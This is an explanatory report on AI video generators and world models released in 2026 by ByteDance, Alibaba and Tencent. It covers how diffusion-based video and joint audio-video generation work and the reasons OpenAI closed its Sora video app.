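# Chinese AI video and world models in 2026 and the closing of OpenAI's Sora

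## How AI video generators and world models work, and who makes them

A video generation model is an AI system that produces a finished clip from a written description, a picture or other input. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, drew wide attention to the technology in February 2024 when it showed Sora, which could make clips up to a minute long. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Between February and April of that year, three Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, released new video generators and world models, which are related systems that produce a scene a user can move through or change. World models take much of their technology from video generators.

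### From noise to a finished clip

ByteDance has not disclosed the architecture or size of Seedance 2.0, the video generator it released in February 2026, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It disclosed more about the first model in the series. *Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of the process and gives figures for each, and the design it describes is a fair guide to how such systems generally work.

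The process starts with compression, because raw video contains so much data. Each pixel takes three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a five-second clip at 24 frames a second and 864 by 480 pixels holds about 150 million numbers. That is far too many for a large neural network to be a practical way of processing them directly. Engineers therefore first train two smaller networks, an encoder that compresses the video into a numerical form called latents and a decoder that rebuilds the video from them.

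Ordinary video files are also compressed, but video generators use a purpose-built encoder instead. Sander Dieleman, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained why in a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer. Formats such as JPEG are designed to make files as small as possible, which often scrambles the structure a generative model needs in order to learn. A purpose-built encoder produces latents that are less compact but easier to model.

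The encoder in Seedance 1.0 compresses video at a fixed rate. It replaces the 3,072 numbers in a block of 16 by 16 pixels across four frames with 48, one sixty-fourth as many. This shrinks the five-second clip to about 2.4 million numbers. The first frame gets its own latents, so the same encoder can treat a still picture as a one-frame video. Any detail that the decoder cannot rebuild is permanently lost, and Gao and colleagues note that the quality of the rebuilding limits how sharp and realistic any generated video can be.

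Next the latents become tokens, the small pieces of data that a transformer processes as a sequence. Transformers are the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, whose tokens are fragments of words. OpenAI's first Sora cut its frames into patches and compressed those into tokens, according to *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Seedance 1.0 uses each position in the grid of latents as one token, with no cutting step. The example clip has 54 positions across, 30 down and 31 in time, or roughly 50,000 tokens.

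The network that does the creative work is a diffusion transformer. It turns random noise into video over repeated steps, and it acquires this ability by practising on real clips that its trainers have spoiled with noise. Gao and colleagues use a version of the method known as flow matching. In its usual form the trainers pick a number *t* between 0 and 1 and blend the latents of a real clip with random noise:

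mixture = (1 − *t*) × clip + *t* × noise

During training, the network receives the mixture and the value of *t* and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the clip, which gives a direction from the clip towards the noise. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise, where *t* is 1. It uses the network to predict the direction, moves the latents a small step the opposite way, and repeats until *t* reaches 0. The result is a new clip that resembles those the network trained on, since there was no clip hidden in the starting noise. Longer and sharper videos need heavier noise in training because it takes more noise to obscure them, and the ByteDance team adjusted its blend accordingly.

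The prompt steers the steps towards a particular clip. A language model converts the prompt into text tokens, which join the video tokens inside the transformer. In an operation called attention, each token's new value depends on the values of other tokens, so the word "red" can change the patch of picture where a coat is forming. Attention takes a lot of computation. If every video token in the example clip drew on every other, each layer of the network would handle about 2.5 billion pairings. Seedance 1.0 splits the work between two kinds of layer. One kind links video tokens only within the same frame, which takes about 80 million pairings, and also brings in the text tokens. The other links video tokens across time, within one window of the picture at a time.

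Gao and colleagues trained Seedance 1.0 on long, detailed captions that describe movement, camera work, appearance and style. People tend to type short requests, so a separate language model rewrites each one in the style of the captions, and few users see the result. ByteDance built this rewriter on Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its rival Alibaba. After the first round of training, the rewriter did not always keep the user's meaning, so the team trained it further on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites. When a clip does not match the user's request, the fault may therefore lie in the rewriting rather than the video model.

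A user can also supply a picture for the clip to start from. The model receives the picture's latents without added noise, alongside the noisy ones, and a marker for the frames it must follow. Newer systems accept several pictures, clips and recordings, known as reference inputs, to imitate or keep consistent.

Once the noise is gone, the decoder turns the latents back into frames. Seedance 1.0 makes its video at 480p, and a second diffusion model then enlarges it to 720p or 1080p and fills in texture. Seedance 1.0 produces no sound, but its successor, which the Seed team presented in *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), has a second branch in its transformer and makes picture and sound together. This is called joint audio-video generation.

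### Distillation

Each step from noise to video requires a full run of a very large network, and an ordinary diffusion model may need dozens of steps. Distillation reduces that number by training a faster "student" model to reach the same result as the slower "teacher" model in fewer steps.

For Seedance 1.0, Gao and colleagues divided the path from noise to clip into segments. They trained the student to jump from any point in a segment to where the teacher's small steps would have led, which alone made the model four times as fast. Two further rounds of training restored picture quality lost by taking larger steps. One trained the student to match the teacher's noise predictions, and the other used a judging network, trained on human preferences, to push the student towards videos that people like. With a lighter decoder and other engineering changes, the model became more than ten times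 as fast, and generated a five-second 1080p clip in 41.4 seconds on Nvidia's L20 chip. In ByteDance's own tests, experts found the student comparable to the teacher in following the prompt, motion, visual quality and faithfulness to a source picture.

Even so, 41 seconds of computing for five seconds of video is about eight times too slow for anyone to watch the video as the model makes it. A standard diffusion model also works on all the frames of a clip at once, so the opening is not ready until the ending is, and nobody can change what happens partway through.

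Researchers at MIT and Adobe used distillation to address both obstacles in a system called CausVid, according to MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds*. The teacher is an ordinary whole-clip diffusion model, but the student learns to predict each frame from the frames before it. The student can therefore produce video as a stream, and a user can give it new instructions while it runs. This ability, called streaming generation, brings a video generator close to being a world model.

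### World models

A video generator delivers a finished clip. The camera goes where it goes, and a viewer who wants to look behind a door has to order another clip. A world model delivers something that the user can act in: walk forward and the street comes nearer, turn round and there is a view in the other direction. (AI researchers also use the phrase more broadly, for any model that predicts the consequences of actions. The narrower sense fits the products of 2026.)

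Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of world model. An online, video-based world model generates live video frame by frame, and the user's actions affect what the next frames show. An offline, 3D-based world model builds a three-dimensional scene once and stores it, so that ordinary graphics software can display it from any viewpoint.

Alibaba's Happy Oyster generates live video, while Tencent's HY-World 2.0 generates stored scenes. A stored scene stays the same when the user walks away and comes back, because its geometry is saved, and a game studio can import it into its usual tools. Live video has no saved geometry, but it can respond to instructions that nobody planned for. The two approaches overlap technically, because HY-World 2.0 uses a video diffusion model to generate the parts of a scene that its starting picture does not show.

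### The companies and their products

ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, develops its AI models in a research team named Seed, which makes the Seedance line of video generators. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) directs users to the ByteDance services Doubao (a general AI assistant), Jimeng and Volcano Engine. Jimeng, Volcano Engine and ByteDance's video editor have different names outside China, which makes news reports about Seedance hard to follow.

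| In China | Abroad | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Jimeng | Dreamina | A website for making images and video with AI |
| Jianying | CapCut | A video-editing app |
| Volcano Engine | BytePlus | A cloud service that sells access to models through an API |

An API is an interface that lets other companies' software use a model for a fee. Seedance 2.0 appears on one public ranking under the name Dreamina. CapCut has the widest reach of these outlets, with a reported 736 million monthly users on mobile devices, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. On 31 July 2026 ByteDance launched a newer version, Seedance 2.5, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds, double the previous limit, as the company announced in ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

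Alibaba, best known for online shopping, reorganised its AI work several times in the first half of 2026. On 16 March it formed a business group, Alibaba Token Hub, led by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. According to Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026), the group took in five existing units: the Tongyi research laboratory, a business line that sells access to models, the Qwen unit, the Wukong unit, and an AI innovation unit.

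Two products from the innovation unit are easy to confuse. HappyHorse-1.0 is a video generator that produces clips, while Happy Oyster is a world model. They were released separately, and neither is a version or a new name of the other.

Reports differ on which Alibaba team developed HappyHorse. In April, Alibaba named the innovation unit as the developer, TechNode reported. By June, Chen (2026), in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*, attributed both HappyHorse and Happy Oyster to Future Life Lab, a group that had been part of Alibaba's shopping business. The lab's head, Zhang Di, had earlier led the development of Kling, the video generator of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. On 8 June, Alibaba merged the lab with Tongyi into a new division, Token Foundry. Tongyi already had its own video generators, the Wan series, and had released Wan2.7 in April.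 DIGITIMES's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit* suggests that the merger may reduce this overlap, though Alibaba has not given this as its reason. On 19 July, Happy Oyster became available in a limited test on Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's model platform, according to *阿里云百炼正式上线HappyOyster 1.0* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, uses the name Hunyuan, shortened to "HY" in HY-World, for its AI models and the team behind them. Some English-language coverage calls HY-World 2.0 Hunyuan 3D. Tencent published the model's code and its weights, the numbers set during training, so that outsiders can run it on their own computers. ByteDance keeps Seedance 2.0 proprietary.

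### February to April 2026

- 12 February: ByteDance announces Seedance 2.0, already available in China, in ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026).
- February to March: ByteDance holds back the model's release abroad during a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios.
- 24 March: OpenAI announces that it will close Sora.
- 26 March: ByteDance begins to offer Seedance 2.0 in CapCut outside China.
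- 7 April: HappyHorse-1.0 appears at the top of a public ranking of video generators, under no company's name.
- 10 April: Alibaba confirms that HappyHorse-1.0 is its own.
- 16 April: Alibaba opens a closed test of Happy Oyster and Tencent releases HY-World 2.0, as reported in CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Happy Oyster world model for real-time 3D creation*.

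## Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI closed Sora mainly because it wanted the computing power for other products. The company gave that reason, and the most detailed reporting from inside OpenAI supports it. By then Sora was also losing money and users, which made it easier to give up. There is less evidence that complaints about deepfakes and copyright drove the decision, and almost none that Chinese competition did.

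### From research project to app

The researchers Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles started Sora after joining OpenAI in early 2023. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that they wanted to build models that could simulate the physical world by generating high-quality video from text. OpenAI previewed the model in February 2024 with clips of woolly mammoths crossing a snowfield and a woman walking down a neon-lit Tokyo street, and released it to the public ten months later. By then many other companies offered video generators, and the release got a mixed reception, according to VentureBeat.

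OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. It produced dialogue and sound effects in sync with the picture. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the first Sora to GPT-1, the first language model in the series that led to ChatGPT, and said Sora 2 might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video". GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first ChatGPT, so OpenAI plainly hoped for a mass audience.

OpenAI released Sora 2 with an app, also called Sora, that worked as a social network for AI clips. Users typed a request and got a ten-second video a few minutes later. They could also upload their own faces to appear in the videos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, let others use his likeness and did not seem to mind when the clips turned violent or absurd. The app went to the top of Apple's App Store while it was still invite-only, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios'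 *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

Interest did not last, and by January 2026 downloads had fallen 45%, according to a figure Axios took from the technology site TechCrunch. *Why Sora failed*, by the research firm Sacra, put monthly downloads at about 3.3 million in November and 1 million in February, a fall of roughly 70%. Usage fell too. Jin and Toonkel cite data from the analytics company Similarweb showing that the number of users worldwide peaked at about one million soon after launch and later dropped below 500,000. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes these as daily users, which would explain why Sacra's figure for monthly users is much higher, at about five million.

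### The Disney agreement

On 11 December 2025, as the Sora app's growth was stalling, OpenAI announced its biggest partnership for Sora, a three-year licensing deal with Disney. The licence would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and Disney planned to show a selection of the videos on Disney+ (Disney, 2025). The licence did not cover any actor's likeness or voice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025).

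Unusually for a licensing deal, the cash was to go from the owner of the characters to the company using them. Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI shares and to become a major customer, using OpenAI's API to build new products and giving ChatGPT to its employees. OpenAI was to pay Disney for the characters entirely in warrants, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Warrants are rights to buy more shares later, on agreed terms.

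Disney saw the deal as proof that it could make a business of licensing its characters for AI. The day before the announcement, it had accused Google in a letter of infringing its copyrights "on a massive scale", Jin and Toonkel report. In February Disney's then chief executive, Bob Iger, told investors that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. OpenAI was also testing a business version of Sora for selected Disney executives to use in marketing and special effects. Disney expected to introduce it as early as that spring.

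The closure ended all of this. Many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before OpenAI made it public. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* cites reports that staff from the two companies had met about a joint project only half an hour before Disney found out. The $1 billion investment never went through, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands.

Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision and would continue to work with AI platforms that respect the rights of creators. Jin and Toonkel report, citing a person familiar with the talks, that by the end of March the company, under its new chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, was discussing other AI tools with more than a dozen possible partners. They do not name the partners or say whether any of the talks concerned video.

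### The announcement and the closing dates

The Sora team announced the closure in a post on X on 24 March 2026. OpenAI had given few signs that it was coming. On 13 March it had closed the first Sora to users in the United States, but Sora 2 was to remain available to them, according to *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, a post on its community forum. The Sora team advertised new editing tools the week before the announcement, and OpenAI presented extra safety tools two days before it.

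OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the Sora app and website, and 24 September 2026 for the API. Developers who had built Sora into their own products had six months to find a replacement. OpenAI advised users to export their videos because it would eventually delete them permanently. Users could use any unspent credits for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

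When OpenAI closed Sora, it also dropped the idea of offering video in ChatGPT, though for a few days it was unclear whether the company would keep making video under another name. On the day of the announcement, Altman told staff that OpenAI would wind down every product that used its video models and would not support video in ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that the company also confirmed the ChatGPT decision to the press. The public confusion began with the farewell post, which first said goodbye to "Sora" and was then changed to say "the Sora app". Press reports also conflicted. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* noted that The Hollywood Reporter understood video was still coming to ChatGPT, while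 The Information reported that OpenAI had shelved the idea.

### OpenAI's explanation

In public, OpenAI's representatives consistently attributed the closure to limited computing power. A spokesperson mentioned growing demand for it in a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The finance chief, Sarah Friar, said more bluntly in a CNBC television interview, "We just are facing a lack of compute," and added that OpenAI often holds back models and features for the same reason. Altman said that he loved Sora and the partnership with Disney. But he also said "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" and named automated researchers and automated companies as the priority, as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*.

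A company has reasons to prefer this explanation, because it makes a failed product sound like a sacrifice for something better. Jin and Toonkel's account is useful because it draws on people who were not speaking for OpenAI and includes details the company had no interest in publishing. OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how the company divided its AI chips among teams. Some were surprised by how many went to Sora, because video tools made little money and did nothing to improve the language models.

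In early 2026 OpenAI had two competing uses for those chips. It was weeks from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed capacity for the coding and business products that would run on it. The Sora team was also about to start training a new video model for ChatGPT. Video models cost far more to create than language models, and OpenAI cancelled the training run after estimating its cost. The company had first intended to drop only the app and keep selling video through ChatGPT, but without a new model it gave up video altogether.

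In this account, the rivals that worried OpenAI were American. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was winning over software engineers, and OpenAI lagged behind in selling AI tools to businesses. Google's Gemini was gaining popularity with consumers. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, so its executives were looking more critically at unprofitable products.

### How much Sora cost

The most widely repeated figure for Sora's running costs is $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion a year. It is an outside estimate, which Forbes published in autumn 2025, a few weeks after the app's launch. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* gives part of the calculation. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes that a ten-second clip could cost OpenAI about $1.30. Sacra adds that each clip took about 40 minutes of chip time, which works out at roughly $2 an hour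 for each chip. (Users waited only a few minutes, so several chips must have shared the work.)

The estimate of $15 million a day was probably too high for most of the app's life. At $1.30 each, that would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day. Even at the app's peak of a million daily users, each user would have needed to make more than eleven clips a day. By the time of the closure, free users were limited to about five.

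Jin and Toonkel report a much lower number. A person familiar with the matter told them that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Forbes estimated spending, whereas a loss is spending minus income. Most of Sora's income came from people who paid $20 or $200 a month for ChatGPT, and it is hard to say how much of that was payment for video. Still, subscriptions seem unlikely to account for a fifteenfold gap. The lower figure deserves more weight because it comes from someone with knowledge of the business.

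Sora's loss of $1 million a day was small for OpenAI. Futurism notes that the company lost about $12 billion in a single quarter of 2025, or about $130 million a day, so closing Sora would have removed less than 1% of that. OpenAI also had willing investors. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), an article for The Verge, reports that in the same week OpenAI said it would raise another $10 billion, which took its latest funding round past $120 billion.

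Chips were harder for OpenAI to get than money. If the whole $1 million was spent on making clips at Sacra's rate, it would have kept about 21,000 chips running day and night. OpenAI could immediately use those chips for another product. This rough calculation shows why a company with so much money might close a service that cost it comparatively little. As early as October 2025, when the app was new and OpenAI was already discussing limits on free videos, Peebles had spoken publicly about having too few chips.

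Falling use made it easier for OpenAI to close Sora. The Decoder at first thought this was probably the deciding factor, because OpenAI would hardly have closed an app that was growing fast. A few days later, after the Wall Street Journal published its account, The Decoder called pressure from Anthropic decisive in *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. The two views are compatible, because Sora's team would have had a much better case for keeping the chips if the app had kept its early momentum.

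### Deepfakes and rights complaints

Sora's content caused trouble from the start. At launch it let users make videos with well-known characters and actors' likenesses, and OpenAI had to tighten the rules within days. Users also made clips of dead celebrities, often Martin Luther King Jr., who in some announced his dream of a new season of the video game *Fortnite*. OpenAI restricted videos of King, Michael Jackson, the children's television host Mister Rogers and other public figures only after their families' estates and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Advocacy groups and academics also warned about realistic deepfakes and sexual or other images made without consent.

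Some OpenAI employees shared these worries. Before the launch, they questioned whether it was safe to let the public make such videos and whether a social network designed to hold people's attention would damage the company's reputation. The complaints made the app more expensive and difficult to run.

But OpenAI did not give these disputes as a reason for closing Sora, and the timing does not fit well. The worst disputes came in autumn 2025. By March 2026 OpenAI had given studios and performers more control over their material, signed a licence with Disney, one of the world's largest owners of characters, and begun testing a version of Sora with safeguards for companies. If copyright had been the main problem, the Disney agreement offered a way to deal with it, but OpenAI gave up that agreement too.

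### Whether Chinese competition played a part

Some outside commentators cite Chinese rivals as one cause. The Decoder listed fierce competition from Chinese models that already beat Sora at lower prices, and argued that OpenAI would have had to invest heavily to keep up. Sacra also judges that ByteDance's Seedance, Kuaishou's Kling and Google's Veo had overtaken Sora. Both present this as their own analysis, without attributing it to anyone at OpenAI. Friar, Altman and the company's spokespeople did not mention Chinese competitors when they explained the closure, and neither do Jin and Toonkel.

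The timing is also evidence against the idea, at least for the systems that drew attention in 2026. Sora's downloads had dropped sharply by January. Seedance 2.0 came out in February and reached CapCut users outside China only after OpenAI had announced the closure. The Alibaba and Tencent systems followed in April.

Older Chinese models could have had some effect. Kling and earlier versions of Seedance were available while Sora was losing users, and OpenAI may have considered them when it worked out what a new video model would cost and whether it could sell one, but nobody has reported this. ByteDance may have hurt Sora more through TikTok than through Seedance. OpenAI wanted people to watch AI videos in its own app, but Sacra points out that they mostly watched them on TikTok and Instagram, which together have billions of users.

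### OpenAI and video since the closure

OpenAI stopped selling video but kept the research team. An internal memo seen by The Information assigned the team to long-term work on world models in the broader sense, with the goal of "automating the physical economy". OpenAI says it aims to use them for robots. By early December 2026, the company appears to have released no product from this work and no new video model.

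OpenAI still does business with companies that make video. In September 2026, its *Higgsfield AI ships new video features in a day with GPT-6 Astra* described how Higgsfield, which sells AI video tools, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to improve its service for making advertisements and to develop new features faster.

Peebles has left OpenAI. He has joined the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg in a start-up that plans to train its own video models and win over filmmakers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. A third founder, Sujay Jaswa, is a former finance chief of the file-storage company Dropbox.

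In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model might return through this start-up. According to a Chinese summary, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the start-up would obtain Sora, adapt it extensively and sell it to film professionals as software or a service, and OpenAI would receive shares in the new company. The two sides had not settled whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights, which AI companies usually guard closely. Neither had commented publicly by 13 October. Such a deal would bring Sora back to market without OpenAI having to run it.

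## How Seedance 2.0 produces picture and sound together

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 generates the picture and the sound of a clip in a single process. The older method generated a silent clip, then used a second model to add a soundtrack. That is good enough for rain or traffic but awkward for speech, because the character's mouth movements are already fixed when the words are added. In joint audio-video generation, picture and sound can adapt to each other while both are being generated.

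ByteDance has published a lot about Seedance 2.0's performance but very little about how it works. The best evidence about its design comes from its predecessor, Seedance 1.5 pro, released on 16 December 2025. ByteDance described only the main features of that model, so the finer detail comes from Seedance 1.0, whose transformer follows the same general plan.

### How picture and sound influence each other

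*Seedance 1.5 pro*, ByteDance's paper on the model of that name, describes a transformer in which a "cross-modal joint module" connects the video and audio branches. The design is a multimodal diffusion transformer (MMDiT), which the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 also uses. An MMDiT has separate weights for each kind of data but processes the different kinds together in the attention step.

Gao and colleagues explain in *Seedance 1.0* how they applied this to text and video. In any transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the network compares its query with the key of every token *j* and converts the results into shares that add up to one:

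share of *j* in *i* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) ÷ Σₘ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a query or key, and the sum runs over all the participating tokens *m*. Token *i* then receives the other tokens' values in proportion to their shares. Because words and patches of video are so different, Seedance 1.0 uses one set of weights to compute queries, keys and values for text and another set for video. They all enter the same calculation, so a patch of video can use information from words as easily as from other patches. The team also normalises the queries and keys before this calculation, because very large values can make training unstable.

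Seedance 1.5 pro adds sound as another kind of data. ByteDance does not explain what happens inside the joint module, but audio and video tokens probably attend to each other in much the same way.

To generate a clip of a slamming door, the model starts with pure noise for both the picture and the sound. At each step, the video branch predicts how to make the picture a little cleaner, the audio branch does the same for the sound, and the joint module passes information between them. Diffusion models generally settle the broad layout in the early steps and the detail in the later ones. So in the early steps, a rough shape might begin to close about three seconds into the clip, and a burst of sound would form at the same point. If the sound falls slightly behind the picture, the next steps can move either the sound or the door, whereas a model that added sound after finishing the video could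 move only the sound.

For this to work, the network must match each moment of sound to the right frame. Seedance 1.0 gives every video token a position in time, height and width, and every text token a position in the sentence. Audio tokens presumably need positions on the same timeline as the frames, but ByteDance has not published how Seedance 1.5 pro aligns them. This gap is significant because accurate timing is the main advantage of generating picture and sound together.

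### Choosing and describing the training clips

A model can learn that a closing door makes a bang only from clips in which the door makes the sound. Much ordinary video is unsuitable because it has added music or a narrator talking about something else. For Seedance 1.5 pro, ByteDance gave priority to clips with matching sound and picture and expressive movement. It also trained the model on different kinds of material in a chosen order, which AI researchers call a curriculum.

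The earlier stages of preparation probably resemble those for Seedance 1.0. For that model, Gao and colleagues took videos from repositories that they describe as public and licensed but do not name. Software cut the videos into clips of up to 12 seconds and cropped the frames to remove as much as possible of any logos, watermarks and subtitles. Other programs removed blurred, shaky or nearly motionless clips, along with pornography and explicit violence. The team kept only the best clip from each group of near-duplicates, then reduced the share of very common subjects and looked for more examples of rare ones.

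The team trained a model based on Tarsier2, an existing video-understanding system, to write the detailed captions. In clips with several shots, each shot had its own detailed caption, in the order of the action. The video model learned from these captions to produce a sequence with cuts in one go and to keep a character recognisable across shots.

The captions used to train Seedance 1.5 pro describe the sound as well as the picture. The model learns from them to connect words with sounds, which it must do to follow a request for a Sichuan accent or a distant crow.

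### Training on several tasks

ByteDance trains one model for several tasks instead of a separate model for each. It trained Seedance 1.5 pro to make video from text or a picture, with or without sound. This probably lets ByteDance still use clips with poor or irrelevant sound to train the model on movement.

Gao and colleagues trained Seedance 1.0 on easier material first. They started with still images at 256 pixels, moved to clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames a second, first at 256 pixels and then at 640, and finished with clips at 24 frames a second. In one-fifth of this training, the model received an opening picture to continue from, and a later stage doubled that share. For the later stage, the team prepared some captions that described only the movement, since the opening picture already showed everything else. This focused the training on predicting what should happen next.

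After this general training, ByteDance trained the model on a smaller set of carefully chosen clips with captions that people had checked. The Seedance 1.0 team sorted these clips into several hundred categories, trained separate copies of the model on different groups and merged the copies into one. For Seedance 1.5 pro, ByteDance also used a high-quality set at this stage, which included sound.

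### Learning from human preferences

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare clips, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the video model then learns to produce clips that the reward model scores highly.

For Seedance 1.0, people chose the best and worst clips on one quality at a time, and a clip could count as the best only if it was no worse than the other in the remaining respects. Gao and colleagues trained three reward models on these choices. One scored whether a clip matched its description and whether objects kept their structure, another scored movement, and the third scored beauty from selected frames. The team tried several common reinforcement learning methods but got the best results from simply maximising the combined score. It repeated the process over several rounds, updating the reward models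 in between.

Seedance 1.5 pro went through a similar process, with rewards for movement, visual appeal and sound quality. ByteDance reports that engineering improvements made this stage nearly three times as fast.

A badly chosen reward can produce a model that scores well but makes dull videos. ByteDance noticed that several leading video models tended to produce slow motion, which looks stable because there is less movement. It therefore included "vividness", a measure covering action, camera movement, atmosphere and emotion, in its tests for Seedance 1.5 pro.

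The last stage makes the model faster. Besides distillation, ByteDance used quantisation, which stores numbers less precisely to save time and memory, and divided the work among several chips. ByteDance says these methods together made Seedance 1.5 pro more than ten times as fast.

### What ByteDance has disclosed about Seedance 2.0

ByteDance published its report on Seedance 2.0 in April 2026, two months after the model's release in China. The report consists almost entirely of test results. It does not give the model's size, the amount of training data, the computing power used or the source of the data. The paper on Seedance 1.5 pro omits the same facts. ByteDance said it trained Seedance 1.0 on thousands of chips but did not give an exact number or a duration.

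The report calls the design "unified", "highly efficient" and "large-scale". The launch announcement also used the word "sparse", according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. In AI, "sparse" usually means that a model saves computation by skipping part of the work. Two common methods are to use only some of the model's weights for each token and to let each token attend to only some of the others. ByteDance had already used the second method to speed up Seedance 1.0. It has not said which one it meant for Seedance 2.0, and it could have used both.

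It is also unclear whether Seedance 2.0 still has separate branches for picture and sound. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes a move from generating two streams in parallel to generating both within one unified system, which suggests a closer combination. But ByteDance had already called Seedance 1.5 pro "unified" and "joint", and that model had two branches, so the wording is weak evidence that the branches have been merged.

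The clearest change is that Seedance 2.0 accepts video and sound as well as the text and pictures that Seedance 1.5 pro worked from. According to the report, as part of training, ByteDance asked evaluators to tell the model's clips from real footage and used the results to adjust its visual style. ByteDance did not publish how often they succeeded.

### What goes in and what comes out

The version of Seedance 2.0 that ByteDance described in April accepted text and up to nine images, three video clips and three sound recordings. It produced clips of 4 to 15 seconds in six aspect ratios, from a very wide 21:9 to an upright 9:16 for phones. The resolution was 480p or 720p, lower than the 1080p available from Seedance 1.0.

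The sound is two-channel stereo, so a passing car can be heard moving from left to right. The model generates dialogue, sound effects and background music together. One clip can contain several shots, and the model can plan the cuts itself if the user does not.

The main things reference inputs can supply are a subject, a movement, a visual effect or a style. The model can also edit an existing video, for instance by replacing a character or the setting. It can lengthen a video by continuing the story in new shots or by extending the footage seamlessly, forwards or backwards. Users can combine some of these tasks, for example by uploading a video and a photograph of the person who should replace its main character.

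Seedance 2.0 probably cannot change only the soundtrack of an existing video. In its own comparison of features, ByteDance lists sound editing as something that neither Seedance 2.0 nor any of the competing models supports. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* includes sound among the things users can edit, and ByteDance's tests have a category for sound editing, but the feature comparison is more specific and so more likely to be correct.

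ByteDance also released a quicker version, Seedance 2.0 Fast. It can make clips of up to 15 seconds at 720p, according to *Seedance 2.0 Fast*, a page on Scenario, a website that offers models from many companies. Scenario no longer supports this version and directs users to Seedance 2.5 Flash.

### One scene from four inputs

Suppose a film-maker wants a 12-second scene on a ferry and has four things to work with:

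- a script, in which a captain stands on deck in the rain, looks towards the harbour lights and says, "We should have been home by now," as a horn sounds far away
- a photograph of the captain, taken in an office
- a clip from a dance rehearsal, in which the camera moves slowly round the dancer
- a recording of an actor reading a recipe aloud

The film-maker first has to explain what each file is for, because any of them could serve several purposes. The rehearsal clip could supply the dancer, her steps, the look of the studio or the camera movement. ByteDance Seed's sample prompts for Seedance 2.5 identify the uploads with labels such as "@Image 1" and "@Video 1". Here the film-maker might write that the captain is the woman in the photograph, the camera moves as it does in the clip, and the captain speaks in the voice from the recording.

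The script supplies the events, their order and the exact words. The rain and the horn also come from the script, since the other files contain no similar sounds. If the script does not mention the colour of the railings or the size of the ferry, the model fills them in.

The photograph is a subject reference, which means the model should take the captain's face, hair and clothes from it and leave out the office. The film-maker could instead have used the photograph as the first frame, but then the video would have opened in the office.

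The model should take only the camera's path and pace from the rehearsal clip. The camera should circle the captain as it circled the dancer, and neither the dancer nor the studio should appear. The model should take the sound of the actor's voice from the recording, but none of the words about flour and butter.

The model then generates the scene and its sound from noise. As it generates the captain's line in the actor's voice, it has to make her lips form the same words at the same time. ByteDance has not explained how Seedance 2.0 feeds the four inputs into this process. It may treat them much as Seedance 1.0 treats an opening picture.

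The voice is probably the part most likely to go wrong. In ByteDance's tests, Seedance 2.0 scored 2.80 out of 3 for following instructions when given a picture of a subject, but 2.29 when given a picture and a voice recording. ByteDance acknowledges that this combination remains difficult. Most of its combined tests used only two kinds of reference, so they don't show much about how often a request with three would succeed. If the film-maker used CapCut, the captain would have to be an invented character, because the app blocks pictures of real faces.

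### Weaknesses

The faults ByteDance lists are especially credible because the same report ranks Seedance 2.0 first in most of its tests. For example, objects can change shape slightly, fine visual noise can appear, and the sound may be distorted. Unusual movements sometimes look physically wrong.

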